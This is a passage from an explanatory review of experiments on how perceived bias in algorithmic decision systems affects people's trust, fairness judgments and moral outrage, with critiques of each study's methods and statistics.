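In the table of charts, LIME's readers scored 17.3 points higher on understanding than readers of the CP profile. The equations predict that they would score 4.7 points higher on perceived bias and about 10 points lower on trust. They actually scored 3.7 points higher on perceived bias and 8.1 points lower on trust.

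These figures do not prove that perceived bias lowers trust. The study assigned charts to people at random, but it did not assign how biased they found the model, so this part of the study has the same weakness as the surveys.

### Changing the model and changing the chart

To test for a cause, Kaufman and colleagues ran three follow-up experiments, each comparing two randomly assigned groups. They report the results as effect sizes, written d:

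d = (average of one group − average of the other) / spread of the scores

Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.

| What the researchers changed | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added exact numbers to the CP profile | 0.68 | 0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replaced the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | 0.44 |
| Kept the biased model but used a chart that made its bias less apparent | −0.07 | −0.27 | 0.20 |

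The second experiment is the most relevant to the argument about bias. In a test, the original model had approved loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women, and for 27% of people over 37 and 5.4% of younger people. The researchers built a replacement that had to approve similar shares of each group, and people who saw it trusted it more (d = 0.44). The replacement was slightly less accurate (79.0% compared with 81.4%), so better accuracy cannot explain the increase in trust.

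In the third experiment, the model was as biased as before. One group saw a simplified chart, while the other could also open graphs of alternative outcomes, which made the display more complex. The second group perceived less bias and trusted the model more. That extra trust was unwarranted, and a lender could gain it the same way without treating anyone more fairly.

The groups were small for effects of this size. If each person counts once, a d of 0.20 between two groups of about 75 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.5, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Yet the paper reports that such a difference would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, which suggests the analysis treated each person's seven sets of answers as if they came from seven different people. When each person counts once, the interval for the effect of the fairer model is about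 0.1 to 0.8, which excludes zero but leaves the size of the effect very uncertain.

It is also unclear whether the fairer model gained trust only because people saw less bias in it. Perceived bias fell by 0.33 standard deviations, while trust rose by 0.44. If the fall in perceived bias were the only cause, trust could have risen by at most 0.33 standard deviations, because the correlation between the two cannot be stronger than −1. Chance or imprecise questions could explain the larger rise.

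Self-interest could also explain this result. Across the first six surveys, participants trusted the model far more (d = 1.26) and saw less bias in it (d = −0.98) when they expected it to lend to them or to be right to refuse them. Half the participants were women, so a model that no longer penalised women may simply have given many of them an answer they preferred.

### Overlap between fairness and trust questions

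The questions themselves link perceived bias to trust. The trust score included whether the model was accurate and whether participants trusted the data behind it. Two of the four questions in the bias score were about whether the model was fair and whether it included potentially discriminating factors. The other two were about whether it used every feature it should and no unnecessary ones. Someone who thinks a lender should also consider an applicant's debts would score higher on perceived bias, and probably lower on trust, even without noticing how the model treats women.

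This overlap probably exaggerates the −2.35 in the mediation analysis. It is less of a problem for the comparison between the biased and the fairer model, which does not depend on the bias questions. Some participants judged even the fairer model discriminatory because they saw sex and age among its inputs, so the bias score partly reflects what people think a lender should be allowed to consider.

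*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) introduces a questionnaire about AI systems used for emotional support, designed to measure perceived bias separately. Again, people who perceived more bias trusted the system less and saw less benefit in it. Even a more precise questionnaire cannot show which of these attitudes came first.

### Giving up money for a fairer model

In Gaba and colleagues' investment game, players chose between a fair model and a biased model that always had the higher average return. For example, the fair model might return 50% for everyone, and the biased model 40% for men and 80% for women. The favoured sex and the size of the gap varied between rounds. In the main experiment, 1,326 people played 48 rounds each. Women chose the fair model 48.7% of the time and men 35.9%, so people often passed up the higher average return, though they took it in most rounds.

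Not all of these choices were sacrifices for fairness, since a man who rejects the biased model in this pairing also avoids a lower return for himself. The researchers therefore had half the participants invest for a client whose gender they did not know. Women in this group chose the fair model 50.0% of the time and men 38.4%. But participants might have chosen it out of caution, since it offered the client a dependable 50% and the biased model offered either 40% or 80%. Asked to explain their choices, some participants said they wanted the safe or consistent model.

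A second experiment, with 410 people, allows a cleaner test. The fair model always returned 50%, and the biased model always averaged 60%.

| Biased model's returns to the two sexes | Choices of the fair model |
|---|---|
| 55% and 65% | 25.7% |
| 35% and 85% | 58.0% |

The average cost of choosing the fair model was the same in both rows, yet people chose it more than twice as often when the gap was large. Part of the increase must be due to self-interest or caution, because a return of 35% is worse than one of 50%. Neither motive applies in the first row, where the biased model paid both sexes more than the fair one did. About a quarter of the choices there were still for the fair model, which left everyone worse off. Some of the people who made them may have been careless, although the researchers had excluded anyone who failed basic checks, such as choosing the higher-paying of two fair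 models. The rest seem to have valued equality more than the imaginary money at stake.

In a third experiment, 209 people saw bar charts of the two models' past returns, sometimes with a warning above one chart that the model was unfair to a specific gender.

| Warning | Choices of the fair model |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0% |
| Above the biased model | 54.2% |
| Above the fair model | 25.4% |

A mistaken belief about bias can evidently change which model people choose, since a false warning turned people away from the fair model even though the chart beside it showed equal returns for men and women.

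Participants may also have guessed from the warning what the researchers wanted to see, especially since each person saw all three versions and could easily spot the comparison. Everyone received the same payment whatever they chose, and someone investing their own savings might be less willing to give up a sixth of the expected return.

### Good training data and biased results

Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, tested whether a company can make up for biased results by assuring people that it prepared its training data with care. They showed 430 people a program that supposedly recognised emotions in photographs of faces. Participants first saw a sample of the training data, in which either all or only half of the happy and sad faces were labelled correctly. They then saw the program classify the faces of two Black and two white people, or saw no results.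 The unbiased version classified all four faces correctly, while the biased version misclassified only the two Black faces.

Chen and Sundar distinguish three kinds of trust. Cognitive trust is confidence in a system's competence and reliability, affective trust is an emotional bond with it, and behavioural trust is a willingness to act on its advice. Here is the average level of cognitive trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, by how credible people found the training data:

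| Results shown | Low credibility | Medium credibility | High credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.37 | 4.87 | 5.62 |
| Unbiased | 4.61 | 5.37 | 5.75 |
| Biased | 3.53 | 3.62 | 3.66 |

Credible training data raised cognitive trust a great deal when people saw no results, but hardly at all when they saw biased ones. Seeing biased results lowered trust most when it would otherwise have been high. People who already doubted the data and saw no results trusted the program about as little as people who saw biased ones.

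Good labels raised the other two kinds of trust even among people who saw the biased results. They made the data seem more credible, which raised behavioural trust by 1.4 to 1.8 points and affective trust by 1.1 to 1.4. Chen and Sundar suggest that people may have dismissed two wrong answers as isolated errors, or given more weight to the training data than to the results.

The wording of the questions may also have contributed. After dropping items that did not fit together statistically, the researchers measured cognitive trust with five negatively worded statements and reversed the scores, so the scores arguably reflect how little people distrusted the program. If so, visible bias made people suspicious whatever they thought of the data, but good data still made them more willing to take the program's advice.

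This experiment cannot show that people object to bias itself, because the biased program was also less accurate. It misread two of the four faces, while the unbiased program misread none. To separate the effect of bias from that of inaccuracy, the researchers would have needed a third program that misread one Black face and one white face. The studies by Kaufman and by Gaba come closer to isolating bias, because their biased models were more accurate or more profitable than the alternatives.

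Chen and Sundar's other experiment, *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), had 597 participants. Some saw that the faces in the training data, or the people who had labelled them, were racially diverse. These participants expected the system to be fairer and trusted it more. According to Chen and Sundar's earlier paper, which describes the same work as Chen's dissertation, expecting fairness could raise trust even in people who then saw biased results. So a reassuring description can lead people to trust a system more than they should.

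The researchers also tried inviting users to give feedback, hoping that people would tolerate a biased system if they expected it to improve. Elon University's *Chris Chen explores how racial diversity cues and user feedback shape trust* reports that the invitation did not significantly affect behavioural trust in the biased system. The invitation backfired when the system was unbiased, especially with white users, who took it as a sign that the system was less useful.

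People seldom detect bias in training data, but they do react to biased results. For *Racial bias in AI training data*, Chen, Sundar and Eunchae Jang ran three experiments with 769 people in total. In some versions, nearly all the happy faces in the training data were white and nearly all the sad ones were Black. Most participants noticed nothing wrong, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, although Black participants were more likely to notice. People suspected bias when they saw the system classify white faces correctly and Black faces incorrectly.

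Few people see such a comparison outside a laboratory. Even in the 2023 experiment, where the program got every Black face wrong and every white face right, participants rated its racial bias at an average of only 4.07 out of 7, just above the midpoint. They rated the unbiased program at 1.70.

### Firms that choose accuracy over fairness

In all of these experiments, participants judged a model. People may judge an organisation more harshly if it knowingly uses a biased model. *Is It Fair to be Accurate?* (Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues, 2026) tested this with vignette experiments, in which people read a short scenario whose details vary at random. A fictional company, FloCos, had to choose between two AI systems for screening job applicants. One was very accurate at finding suitable candidates but favoured men over equally skilled women. The other was less accurate but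 gave both sexes an equal chance. Participants learned which system the company had chosen, then rated their feelings about the company on seven-point scales.

In a study of 113 British participants, people condemned a company more for choosing a biased hiring system than for choosing a fair one (mean scores 2.58 and 1.74, d = 0.60). The condemnation score combined feelings such as anger, contempt and disgust. People also felt less gratitude and admiration towards the company when it chose the biased system. A second study, with 110 people, replaced hiring with dismissal and had similar results.

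These researchers also used mediation analysis. In the hiring study, choosing the biased system raised condemnation by 0.94 points, and each point of condemnation was associated with a 0.77-point increase in readiness to speak badly of the company. The indirect effect is the product of these two figures, 0.72. As with the loan model, the researchers randomized only the choice of system, not the level of condemnation.

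A third study gave numbers for the trade-off. Everyone the biased system selected had the skills for the job, compared with either 90% or 60% of those the fair system selected.

| Share of the fair system's hires with the required skills | Condemnation if the firm chose the biased system | Condemnation if it chose the fair system | Praise if it chose the biased system | Praise if it chose the fair system |
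|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.27 | 1.43 | 1.74 | 2.73 |
| 60% | 2.33 | 1.75 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

When choosing the fair system sacrificed little accuracy, people praised the company more for choosing it. When four in ten of the people the fair system hired lacked the skills, the extra praise shrank by more than half, and the remaining difference could have been chance. But people still condemned the company more for choosing the biased system, even though that system never hired anyone unqualified. Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues conclude that people will accept a limited loss of accuracy for the sake of fairness.

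The condemnation was mild, averaging less than 3 out of 7 in every study even for the biased choice. The researchers also measured feelings about the company and willingness to criticise or recommend it. Their results are evidence about public approval of a firm's decision but not about whether anyone would trust the model, because a person could believe every prediction the biased system makes and still be angry that the company uses it.

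### How far the results apply to medicine

None of these experiments involved a decision that could kill someone. In the hiring scenarios, a less accurate system mainly harms the employer, who hires some unsuitable staff. In medicine, lower accuracy can harm patients, so people might be less willing to accept it in exchange for fairness. But they might also object more to bias, because some people in the disadvantaged group would die rather than miss out on a job.

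The participants also differed from patients. Most came from websites that pay people to complete surveys, and in Chen and Sundar's first experiment 79.5% were white. They had no stake in the outcome and usually spent a few minutes with the model. Someone waiting for a diagnosis has more reason to care about a model's errors but may have less opportunity to examine them.

In *Effects of Fairness and Explanation on Trust in Ethical AI*, Angerschmid, Theuermann and colleagues asked 25 university students to accept or reject an AI's decisions about monthly health insurance premiums. In some cases, the students read that men paid €30 more than women with a similar profile. In others, they read that the system treated both sexes alike, or read nothing about fairness. They trusted the system less when they read that it was unfair than when they read nothing about fairness. Reading that it was fair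 did not raise their trust by a statistically significant amount.

If this asymmetry is real, people assume that a system is fair until they hear otherwise. The difference in trust between Kaufman and colleagues' fairer and biased loan models would then come mostly from a loss of trust in the biased one, and a hospital should expect little gain in trust from announcing that its model has passed a fairness test. But with only 25 students, Angerschmid and colleagues could easily have missed a modest benefit. The decision in their experiment also concerned the price of insurance, not treatment.

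Experiments set in medicine have addressed different questions. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, published in 2026, describes three experiments in which people classified tissue samples with help from a biased AI. The clinic, the syndromes and the AI were fictitious. The researchers tested whether warnings would stop participants from following the AI's incorrect recommendations, so they examined people's decisions rather than their stated trust. Bias in this study appears to mean consistent error, not worse service for one group of patients than another.

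*Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* measured trust in a randomised online survey. Respondents trusted a doctor less, and were less willing to seek that doctor's help, if the description mentioned that the doctor used AI. Trust was highest when the doctor explicitly refused to use AI. The effect was similar across age, sex, education and political party. The researchers varied whether the doctor used AI, not whether the AI was biased, so using AI in a diagnosis can reduce trust in a doctor even when nobody has told the patient about a bias. Some respondents may already have had bias in mind, but others may have been thinking of errors, or of a doctor who leaves the thinking to AI.

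## How the reaction depends on who is harmed and who decides

The same biased model can anger one person and leave another unmoved. The reaction depends partly on whether the model has just decided for or against the person, and whether it disadvantages their group. It also depends on what they believe about the decision-maker, because people judge a model and a human differently for the same discrimination.

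### Personal outcomes and group bias

Kaufman and colleagues found that people trusted a loan model far more if they expected a decision in their favour, but the researchers had not assigned those expectations at random. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) randomly assigned outcomes in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and told them that the site was testing an algorithm for awarding its "Master" qualification, which gives workers access to exclusive tasks that often pay more. Participants therefore believed they had a stake in the result until the researchers revealed that the algorithm did not exist.

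Participants first saw a table of the algorithm's error rates. In the unbiased version, the rate was between 6.2% and 6.5% for every group. In the biased version, it was 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, and ranged from 0.7% for white people to 14.1% for people whose race was listed as "other". The researchers then told each person, at random, that they had passed or failed, and asked six questions about the fairness of the process.

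Among the 579 people analysed, failing lowered the average fairness rating by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, and seeing the biased table lowered it by 0.40. The fitted equation gives these ratings for someone who had expected to pass:

| | Unbiased algorithm | Biased algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Told they had passed | 4.93 | 4.54 |
| Told they had failed | 3.90 | 3.50 |

People who passed a heavily biased test tended to rate it as fairer than people who failed an unbiased test rated theirs. Failing lowered fairness ratings by 1.14 points more among participants without a bachelor's degree than among those with a postgraduate degree, whose ratings hardly depended on whether they passed.

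The relative size of the two effects depends on how much bias the table showed and how much the qualification was worth, and Wang and colleagues tested only one level of each. An error rate is also an ambiguous sign of bias, since an error can mean wrongly passing someone as well as wrongly failing them. Even so, the result suggests that if a bank asks its customers whether its model is fair, their answers will partly depend on whether they got a loan. Outside an experiment, people usually learn their own result and never see the error rates for other groups, which would make the personal outcome matter even more.

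### Race and discrimination against oneself

People can also interpret the same bad outcome differently. Kim, Lee and Oh (2024), in *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, asked 604 people in the United States (442 white people and 162 people of colour) to think of a friend of another race who matched them in gender, age, education and economic status. Participants then read nine scenarios in which they and the friend used the same automated system and one of them fared worse. For example, a bank's website offered one of them a higher interest rate, or a voice assistant failed to recognise one of them more often. The participant fared worse in every scenario for half the sample, and the friend did for the other half.

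The table gives average answers on scales from 1 to 7.

| | People of colour: friend worse off | People of colour: self worse off | White people: friend worse off | White people: self worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 2.89 | 2.49 | 2.57 | 2.84 |
| Fairness of the outcome | 3.31 | 2.83 | 3.09 | 3.14 |
| Outcome is questionable | 4.89 | 5.36 | 5.37 | 4.69 |
| Likely to happen in everyday life | 3.96 | 4.07 | 4.32 | 3.50 |

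People of colour trusted the systems less when they were the ones worse off, while white participants trusted them more. White participants' fairness ratings barely changed, so the reactions were opposite for trust but not clearly for fairness. The fairness ratings are also hard to interpret, because the question asked how fair the outcome was "for you" even when the friend lost out.

The likelier explanation is that the two groups recognised discrimination in different places, not that white people prefer to be discriminated against. The scenarios did not give race as the reason for the outcome, so participants had to infer it. A white applicant who is charged more than a Black friend may put it down to some detail of the application, whereas charging a Black applicant more than a white friend resembles a familiar injustice. White participants also thought such an outcome less likely in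 their everyday lives when it went against them. Kim and colleagues likewise read the answers as reflecting what each group experiences and observes in the real world.

The experiment had no version in which both friends did equally well, so it cannot show how much discrimination reduced either group's trust. It does show that trust depended on the kind of decision. Trust was lowest when the system set insurance premiums, recommended jobs with lower salaries or charged more interest. It was among the highest when a health app told one friend that they had a greater risk of infectious disease. A higher premium is plainly a loss, but a higher risk estimate could be correct or even useful, so people may find it harder to recognise bias in a medical prediction than in a price.

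### Differences between women and men

Utz (2024), in *How Gender and Type of Algorithmic Group Discrimination Influence Ratings*, expected people to judge bias by self-interest, so that women would object more than men to a model that favours men. Two experiments, with 594 and 399 participants, tested this. Participants imagined applying for a bank loan and saw how often the bank's algorithm mistakenly lent to people who could not repay. The unbiased version made this mistake about equally often for both sexes. The biased version made it for 10.8% of men and 6.2% of women in the first experiment, and for 12.8% and 4.2% in the second. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the algorithm disadvantaged certain groups.

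| | Men's rating | Women's rating |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, unbiased | 4.49 | 5.00 |
| First experiment, favouring men | 5.20 | 5.06 |
| Second experiment, unbiased | 4.20 | 4.65 |
| Second experiment, favouring men | 5.24 | 5.28 |

Women and men judged the biased algorithm almost identically, but women thought the unbiased one more discriminatory than men did, perhaps because they expect lending algorithms to work against them. The pattern was the same in both experiments, although in the second it was statistically clear only among participants who had understood the figures. Angerschmid and colleagues' small study of insurance premiums suggested that people assume a system is fair until they hear otherwise. Utz's results suggest that women make this assumption less readily than men. If so, a lender that removed the bias from its model would get less recognition for it from the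 women it had previously harmed than from men.

Women also objected to bias that was not against women. In the first experiment, they rated an algorithm that favoured married people over single people as more discriminatory (5.47) than one that favoured men. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, the biased table showed an error rate four times as high for women as for men, yet women's fairness ratings did not fall detectably more than men's, although women did react more strongly to failing.

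The investment game described earlier is also evidence that self-interest alone does not explain the reaction. Women chose the fair model more often than men even when they were investing for a client and the bias could not cost them anything, although greater caution among women could also explain this.

The algorithm's bias did not significantly change how permissible participants thought it was for the algorithm to decide on loans in either of Utz's full samples. But many participants had misread the evidence. In the first experiment, only 47.2% of those shown the algorithm that favoured men recognised this, and 28.9% thought it favoured women. In the second experiment, participants who understood what they had seen rated the biased algorithm as less permissible (3.18) than the unbiased one (3.62). This comparison is weaker evidence than a full experiment, because people who correctly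 spot a bias may differ from people who correctly spot that there is none. Still, the result is what one would expect if bias can reduce acceptance only once people notice it.

### Telling people where the bias comes from

One way to try to help people notice bias is to explain that models learn from past decisions, including prejudiced ones. *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) tested such explanations on 716 US residents. All of them read about a company whose hiring algorithm gave Black applicants lower scores than white applicants with similar qualifications. Half had first read two paragraphs about employers' long history of discriminating against Black applicants. The study also varied what participants read about how the algorithm worked. Some read nothing, some read that it learned from past human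 decisions, and some read in addition that it would repeat any biases in those decisions.

On average, participants said they did not trust the algorithm (−1.40 on a scale from −3 to 3). Explaining how it learned made no difference. Describing the history of discrimination made no difference in the sample as a whole either, because opposite reactions cancelled out. White participants who had read the history trusted the algorithm less and thought it less fair, while participants from racial minorities who had read it trusted the algorithm more and thought it fairer.

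Lima and colleagues suggest that a reminder of human prejudice may make an algorithm look objective by comparison, even to people it discriminates against. If so, the minority participants, unlike the white participants, were comparing the algorithm with the recruiters they would otherwise face. However, only 127 of the 344 minority participants were Black, so most did not belong to the group that the algorithm harmed in the story.

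This result complicates Nong and Platt's finding that people who have experienced discrimination in health care have less trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. Unfair treatment by an institution's staff can make someone suspicious of everything the institution does, including its software, but it can also make the software seem like a way to avoid the staff. The reaction may depend on whether the person sees the model as the institution's tool or as a replacement for its staff.

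### The same mistake by an analyst and by a model

People's judgments of a biased model also depend on what they think of a human who makes the same mistake. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) showed 179 Mechanical Turk workers the same assessments of ten loan applicants, five men and five women. Some participants read that a credit analyst had made the assessments, and others read that a statistical model had. Participants guessed whether each assessment was right, learned whether the applicant had repaid, and rated the assessor.

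The assessor always made four mistakes, each time predicting that someone would default when they in fact repaid. The mistakes affected two men and two women in the unbiased version, and four women in the biased version. Both versions were therefore equally accurate, unlike the programs in Chen and Sundar's experiment.

People rated the model and the analyst similarly until the first mistake, after which the model's ratings fell further. The table shows the gap as effect sizes, where negative figures mean that people judged the model more harshly.

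| What participants rated | Gap after all ten applicants | Gap in the change after a first mistake, biased version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.27 | −0.71 |
| Fairness | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| How understandable the assessments were | −0.41 | −0.85 |
| Suitability for real loan decisions | −0.53 | −0.46 |

In the unbiased version, the gaps after the first mistake ranged from −0.11 to −0.35, and none was statistically significant. Mok and colleagues conclude that people punish a model more than a human specifically for biased errors. By the end of the experiment, participants rated a biased analyst about the same as an unbiased model.

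The written comments were also more critical of the model. Of the comments the researchers could classify, 24% of those about the model called it unfair, compared with 9% for the analyst. Only 6% of comments praised the model, while 25% praised the analyst. Two people who had watched the analyst wrongly reject only women called the analyst fair.

The evidence that people judge the model more harshly overall is firmer than the evidence that bias widens the gap. With about 45 people in each of the four groups, an effect size has a margin of error of roughly 0.4 in either direction, so a significant gap in one version and a non-significant gap in the other may not differ reliably. It is also unclear whether participants could have recognised bias at that stage. Someone who has seen one creditworthy woman rejected has not yet seen a pattern, although they might start to suspect one if the model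 had been right about several men.

### Less outrage at an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues report eight studies that seem to show the opposite. They based their scenarios on a recruitment program that Amazon developed and then scrapped. The program marked down applications containing terms such as "women's chess club captain". In the second study, 770 people read that a technology company hired almost no women because either an algorithm or a human recruiter gave women lower ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, their outrage at the discrimination averaged 61.1 when an algorithm was responsible and 73.4 when a human was (d = 0.42).

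Bigman and colleagues attribute the difference to motive. Participants thought the algorithm less prejudiced than the recruiter (59.4 compared with 74.7), and in a mediation analysis this accounted for the whole difference in outrage. As with the loan model, a mediation analysis alone cannot establish the cause, so the researchers also changed what people knew about the programmers. These are the average ratings in that study, on scales from 1 to 7:

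| Who discriminated against women | Perceived prejudice | Outrage |
|---|---|---|
| A human recruiter | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| An algorithm from a company hostile to women | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| An algorithm whose makers were not described | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| An algorithm from a company that treated women equally | 3.79 | 4.96 |

When participants had reason to suspect an algorithm's makers of sexism, the algorithm provoked as much outrage as a human did. People apparently take into account who built the software. The Mechanical Turk experiment supports this reading, since the biased table lowered fairness ratings by about 1.1 points when an outside company had built the algorithm, but by only about 0.1 when the site's own computer scientists had. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may assume an internal team has good reasons for uneven error rates and doubt that a contractor cares about workers'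 interests.

Another study casts some doubt on motive as the full explanation. Describing the algorithm as humanlike, with its own tastes and opinions, raised its perceived prejudice from 46.4 to 59.8 out of 100 but left outrage unchanged at about 52. The researchers think the description also made people more forgiving, which offset the effect on outrage.

The lower outrage itself looks fairly robust. In the second study, the difference was not significant among the first 240 people recruited, and the researchers then enlarged the sample, which raises the risk of a false positive. But they found the same difference in five further studies, which covered discrimination by race and age as well as gender, with effect sizes from 0.26 to 0.80. The difference also appeared among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, and was larger among those who said they knew more about AI.

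Lower outrage could have legal consequences. When 225 men read that rejected applicants were suing a company for intentional discrimination, they rated its liability at 49.1 out of 100 if an algorithm had done the screening and 66.6 if a person had. Companies also received less praise for hiring more women if the increase resulted from using an algorithm.

### Whether the two findings conflict

People can be both harsher and more lenient towards a biased model than towards a biased human, because they are judging different things. Mok and colleagues asked whether the assessor was accurate and fit to make real loan decisions, which is a question about what it will do next. Bigman and colleagues mostly asked how angry people were about something that had already happened, which depends on why it happened. Someone may be less angry at a biased model than at a biased human and still be less willing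 to let it make decisions.

Mayer and colleagues base trust on perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. When an algorithm discriminates, it seems to lose less trust than a human would on benevolence and integrity, because people see less malice in it, but more on ability. People may expect a model to repeat its mistake every time, whereas a person might feel ashamed, respond to a warning or make an exception, although neither team tested this explanation.

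The Norwegian study offers some direct evidence that people can blame an algorithm less than a person without having more confidence in it. Participants were less outraged by the algorithm than by the recruiter, but there was no significant difference in how strongly they wanted the company to discard the algorithm or fire the recruiter. They were also about equally worried by the discrimination in both cases. With only 155 participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but it found no sign that milder outrage made people more willing to keep the algorithm.

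Both teams also asked about fairness, and these results are more directly comparable. In Bigman and colleagues' third study, 458 people rated the fairness of the company's hiring process after learning that it discriminated. The average rating was 17.9 out of 100 with an algorithm and 20.3 with a human. This difference is not significant. It is in the same direction as the difference in the loan study, but only about a third as large in standard deviations. Participants in the hiring study were told that women received systematically lower ratings, whereas those in the loan study had to work out for themselves whether the assessor was unfair. Being told this pushed fairness ratings in the hiring study close to the bottom of the scale in both the algorithm and human groups, which left little room for a gap.

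The third study also shows that people can object to an algorithm before it does anything wrong. When participants first learned how the company screened applicants, those who read about an algorithm were more outraged (23.6) than those who read about a human recruiter (11.4). News of the discrimination then raised outrage by 41 points for the algorithm and 49 points for the human, leaving no significant difference between them. Measuring only the final level would have missed the initial difference, and measuring only the increase would have suggested that people are more lenient towards algorithms.

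The loan study is the more relevant of the two to the argument that bias causes distrust, because its questions were about future decisions. Outrage also matters, because if people are less angry when a model discriminates, they may put less pressure on a hospital or a police force to fix the model, even if they have lost confidence in it.

### From one failed model to others

Most people have heard of at most a few biased models, so bias can damage trust in the whole field only if people generalise from those models to others. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2022) tested whether they do in a series of experiments on AI in government services, such as the allocation of benefits. People were more likely to expect a different algorithm to fail after one algorithm had failed than to expect a different official to fail after one official had. The researchers call this algorithmic transference and attribute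 it to people's belief that AI systems are more alike than humans are.

This could explain how a scandal over one biased model reduces trust in a model that nobody has found to be biased. Some generalisation is reasonable, for instance between two programs that both use predicted cost of care as a proxy for need. But a flaw in a program that scores defendants is little evidence of a flaw in one that reads X-rays, so distrust that spreads from the first to the second may be unwarranted. The experiments concerned failures in general, so they do not show that distrust spreads further after news of bias than after news of ordinary errors.

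### Preferring an algorithm to a prejudiced person

People who expect prejudice from humans may want a model to decide instead. Kim and colleagues report that Bigman, Yam and colleagues (2021) found that the threat of racial inequality increased people's preference for automated decisions, especially among minorities. Utz cites a similar result by Pethig and Kroenung (2023), in which women who feared being disadvantaged by a prejudiced person preferred to be evaluated by an algorithm. These preferences are consistent with the reaction of the minority participants who had read about the history of racism in hiring.

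These results may be compatible with the finding that women suspect even an unbiased lending algorithm of discrimination, because a woman may think that the algorithm is somewhat biased and that the loan officer is worse. People have to compare the algorithm with a person when they choose between the two, but not when they rate the algorithm on its own. In one of the studies by Bigman and colleagues, participants who had just read that a recruiter or an algorithm discriminated against women still rated the algorithm as twice as objective (51.0 out of 100, compared with 25.5 for the recruiter).

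People do not always prefer a model to a human they expect to be prejudiced. Most respondents in Rojahn and colleagues' survey wanted a human to make emergency decisions even though they thought humans were more prone to bias. People may feel they have more to lose by avoiding a doctor in an emergency than by avoiding a recruiter they expect to rate them unfairly.

A preference for the algorithm is warranted only if it discriminates less than the human, which people may find hard to judge. Kim and colleagues also cite Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021), who found that people who assume algorithms are fair are less likely to recognise racial or gender disparities in an algorithm's decisions than in a human's. Someone who chooses a model to avoid human prejudice could therefore be slow to notice that the model's decisions reproduce it.

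## Choice experiments on the severity of the outcome

The experiments on biased models varied how a model treated different groups of people, while other experiments left out bias and varied how much harm a mistake would do. If people avoid a model just because more is at stake, some of the distrust in medicine and criminal justice would exist even if every model were fair.

### What a cost calculation predicts

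Someone choosing between a human and a model can compare how often each makes mistakes and what a mistake costs. Let h be the probability that the human errs, m the probability that the model errs, and L the cost of an error. Some people also dislike using a model whatever the decision is about, and c is the cost of that dislike to them. The expected costs are:

human: h × L

model: m × L + c

The person should therefore choose the model when

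(h − m) × L > c

Suppose the human errs 10% of the time and the model 6%, and the dislike is worth 10.

| Cost of an error (L) | Expected saving from using the model | Cost of the dislike (c) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 10 | Human |
| 10,000 | 400 | 10 | Model |

The model becomes the better choice once the loss from an error exceeds 250. Someone who dislikes the model more would switch to it only at higher stakes. But no fixed dislike, however strong, can make a person choose the model when little is at stake and the human when a lot is. If the model is more accurate, higher stakes should make it more acceptable.

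The opposite pattern is still possible, but only if the dislike grows faster than the stakes. If c is always the same fraction of L, the stakes cancel out of the comparison. In the example, someone whose dislike was worth 3 when an error cost 100, and 500 when it cost 10,000, would switch from the model to the human.

The pattern can also arise if people do not believe the stated error rates. Suppose someone thinks the model errs 12% of the time and the human 10%, but values the model's convenience at 10. If each error causes a loss of 100, the model's extra errors add an average loss of only 2, so the person uses the model. If each error causes a loss of 10,000, they add 200, and the person chooses the human. This choice is sensible if the 12% is right, so greater caution at high stakes is not always a mistake.

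### Six services with the same success rates

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) tested whether people accept a better algorithm more readily when the consequences are serious. In November 2020, they asked 143 students at Ostfalia University of Applied Sciences in Wolfsburg, Germany, to imagine running a business. Each student decided whether an algorithm or human experts should provide one of six services to the customers, from driving passengers to forecasting the weather. For every service, students read that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the human experts 60%.

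The students received €2 for taking part and another €4 if the service succeeded, which was decided by drawing a card. Seven of the ten cards were winning cards for students who had chosen the algorithm, and six of the ten for those who had chosen the experts. Choosing the algorithm was therefore worth an extra 40 cents on average, whatever the service. Before choosing, each student rated how serious the situation was, from 0 to 10.

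Filiz and colleagues counted every choice of the human experts as algorithm aversion, since it lowered the student's expected payment.

| Service | Students | Average seriousness | Rejected the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving passengers | 25 | 8.88 | 48.0% |
| Evaluating MRI scans | 24 | 9.42 | 45.8% |
| Evaluating criminal case files | 22 | 8.68 | 54.5% |
| Matching people on a dating site | 24 | 6.33 | 25.0% |
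| Selecting recipes for meal boxes | 23 | 7.87 | 39.1% |
| Forecasting the weather | 25 | 5.52 | 24.0% |

Overall, 49.3% of students rejected the algorithm for the three services with potentially serious consequences, compared with 29.2% for the other three. A gap this large would arise by chance about 14 times in 1,000. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few students, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 36 percentage points. The figures for single services are even less certain, since one student choosing differently would change any of them by about four points.

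The effect is the opposite of what the cost calculation predicts for people who believe the stated success rates. Nobody had told the students that the algorithms were biased, yet about half of the students turned down the more successful option for the serious services. People can evidently refuse a model in these fields without having found bias in it, although some students may have suspected bias.

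### Differences other than severity

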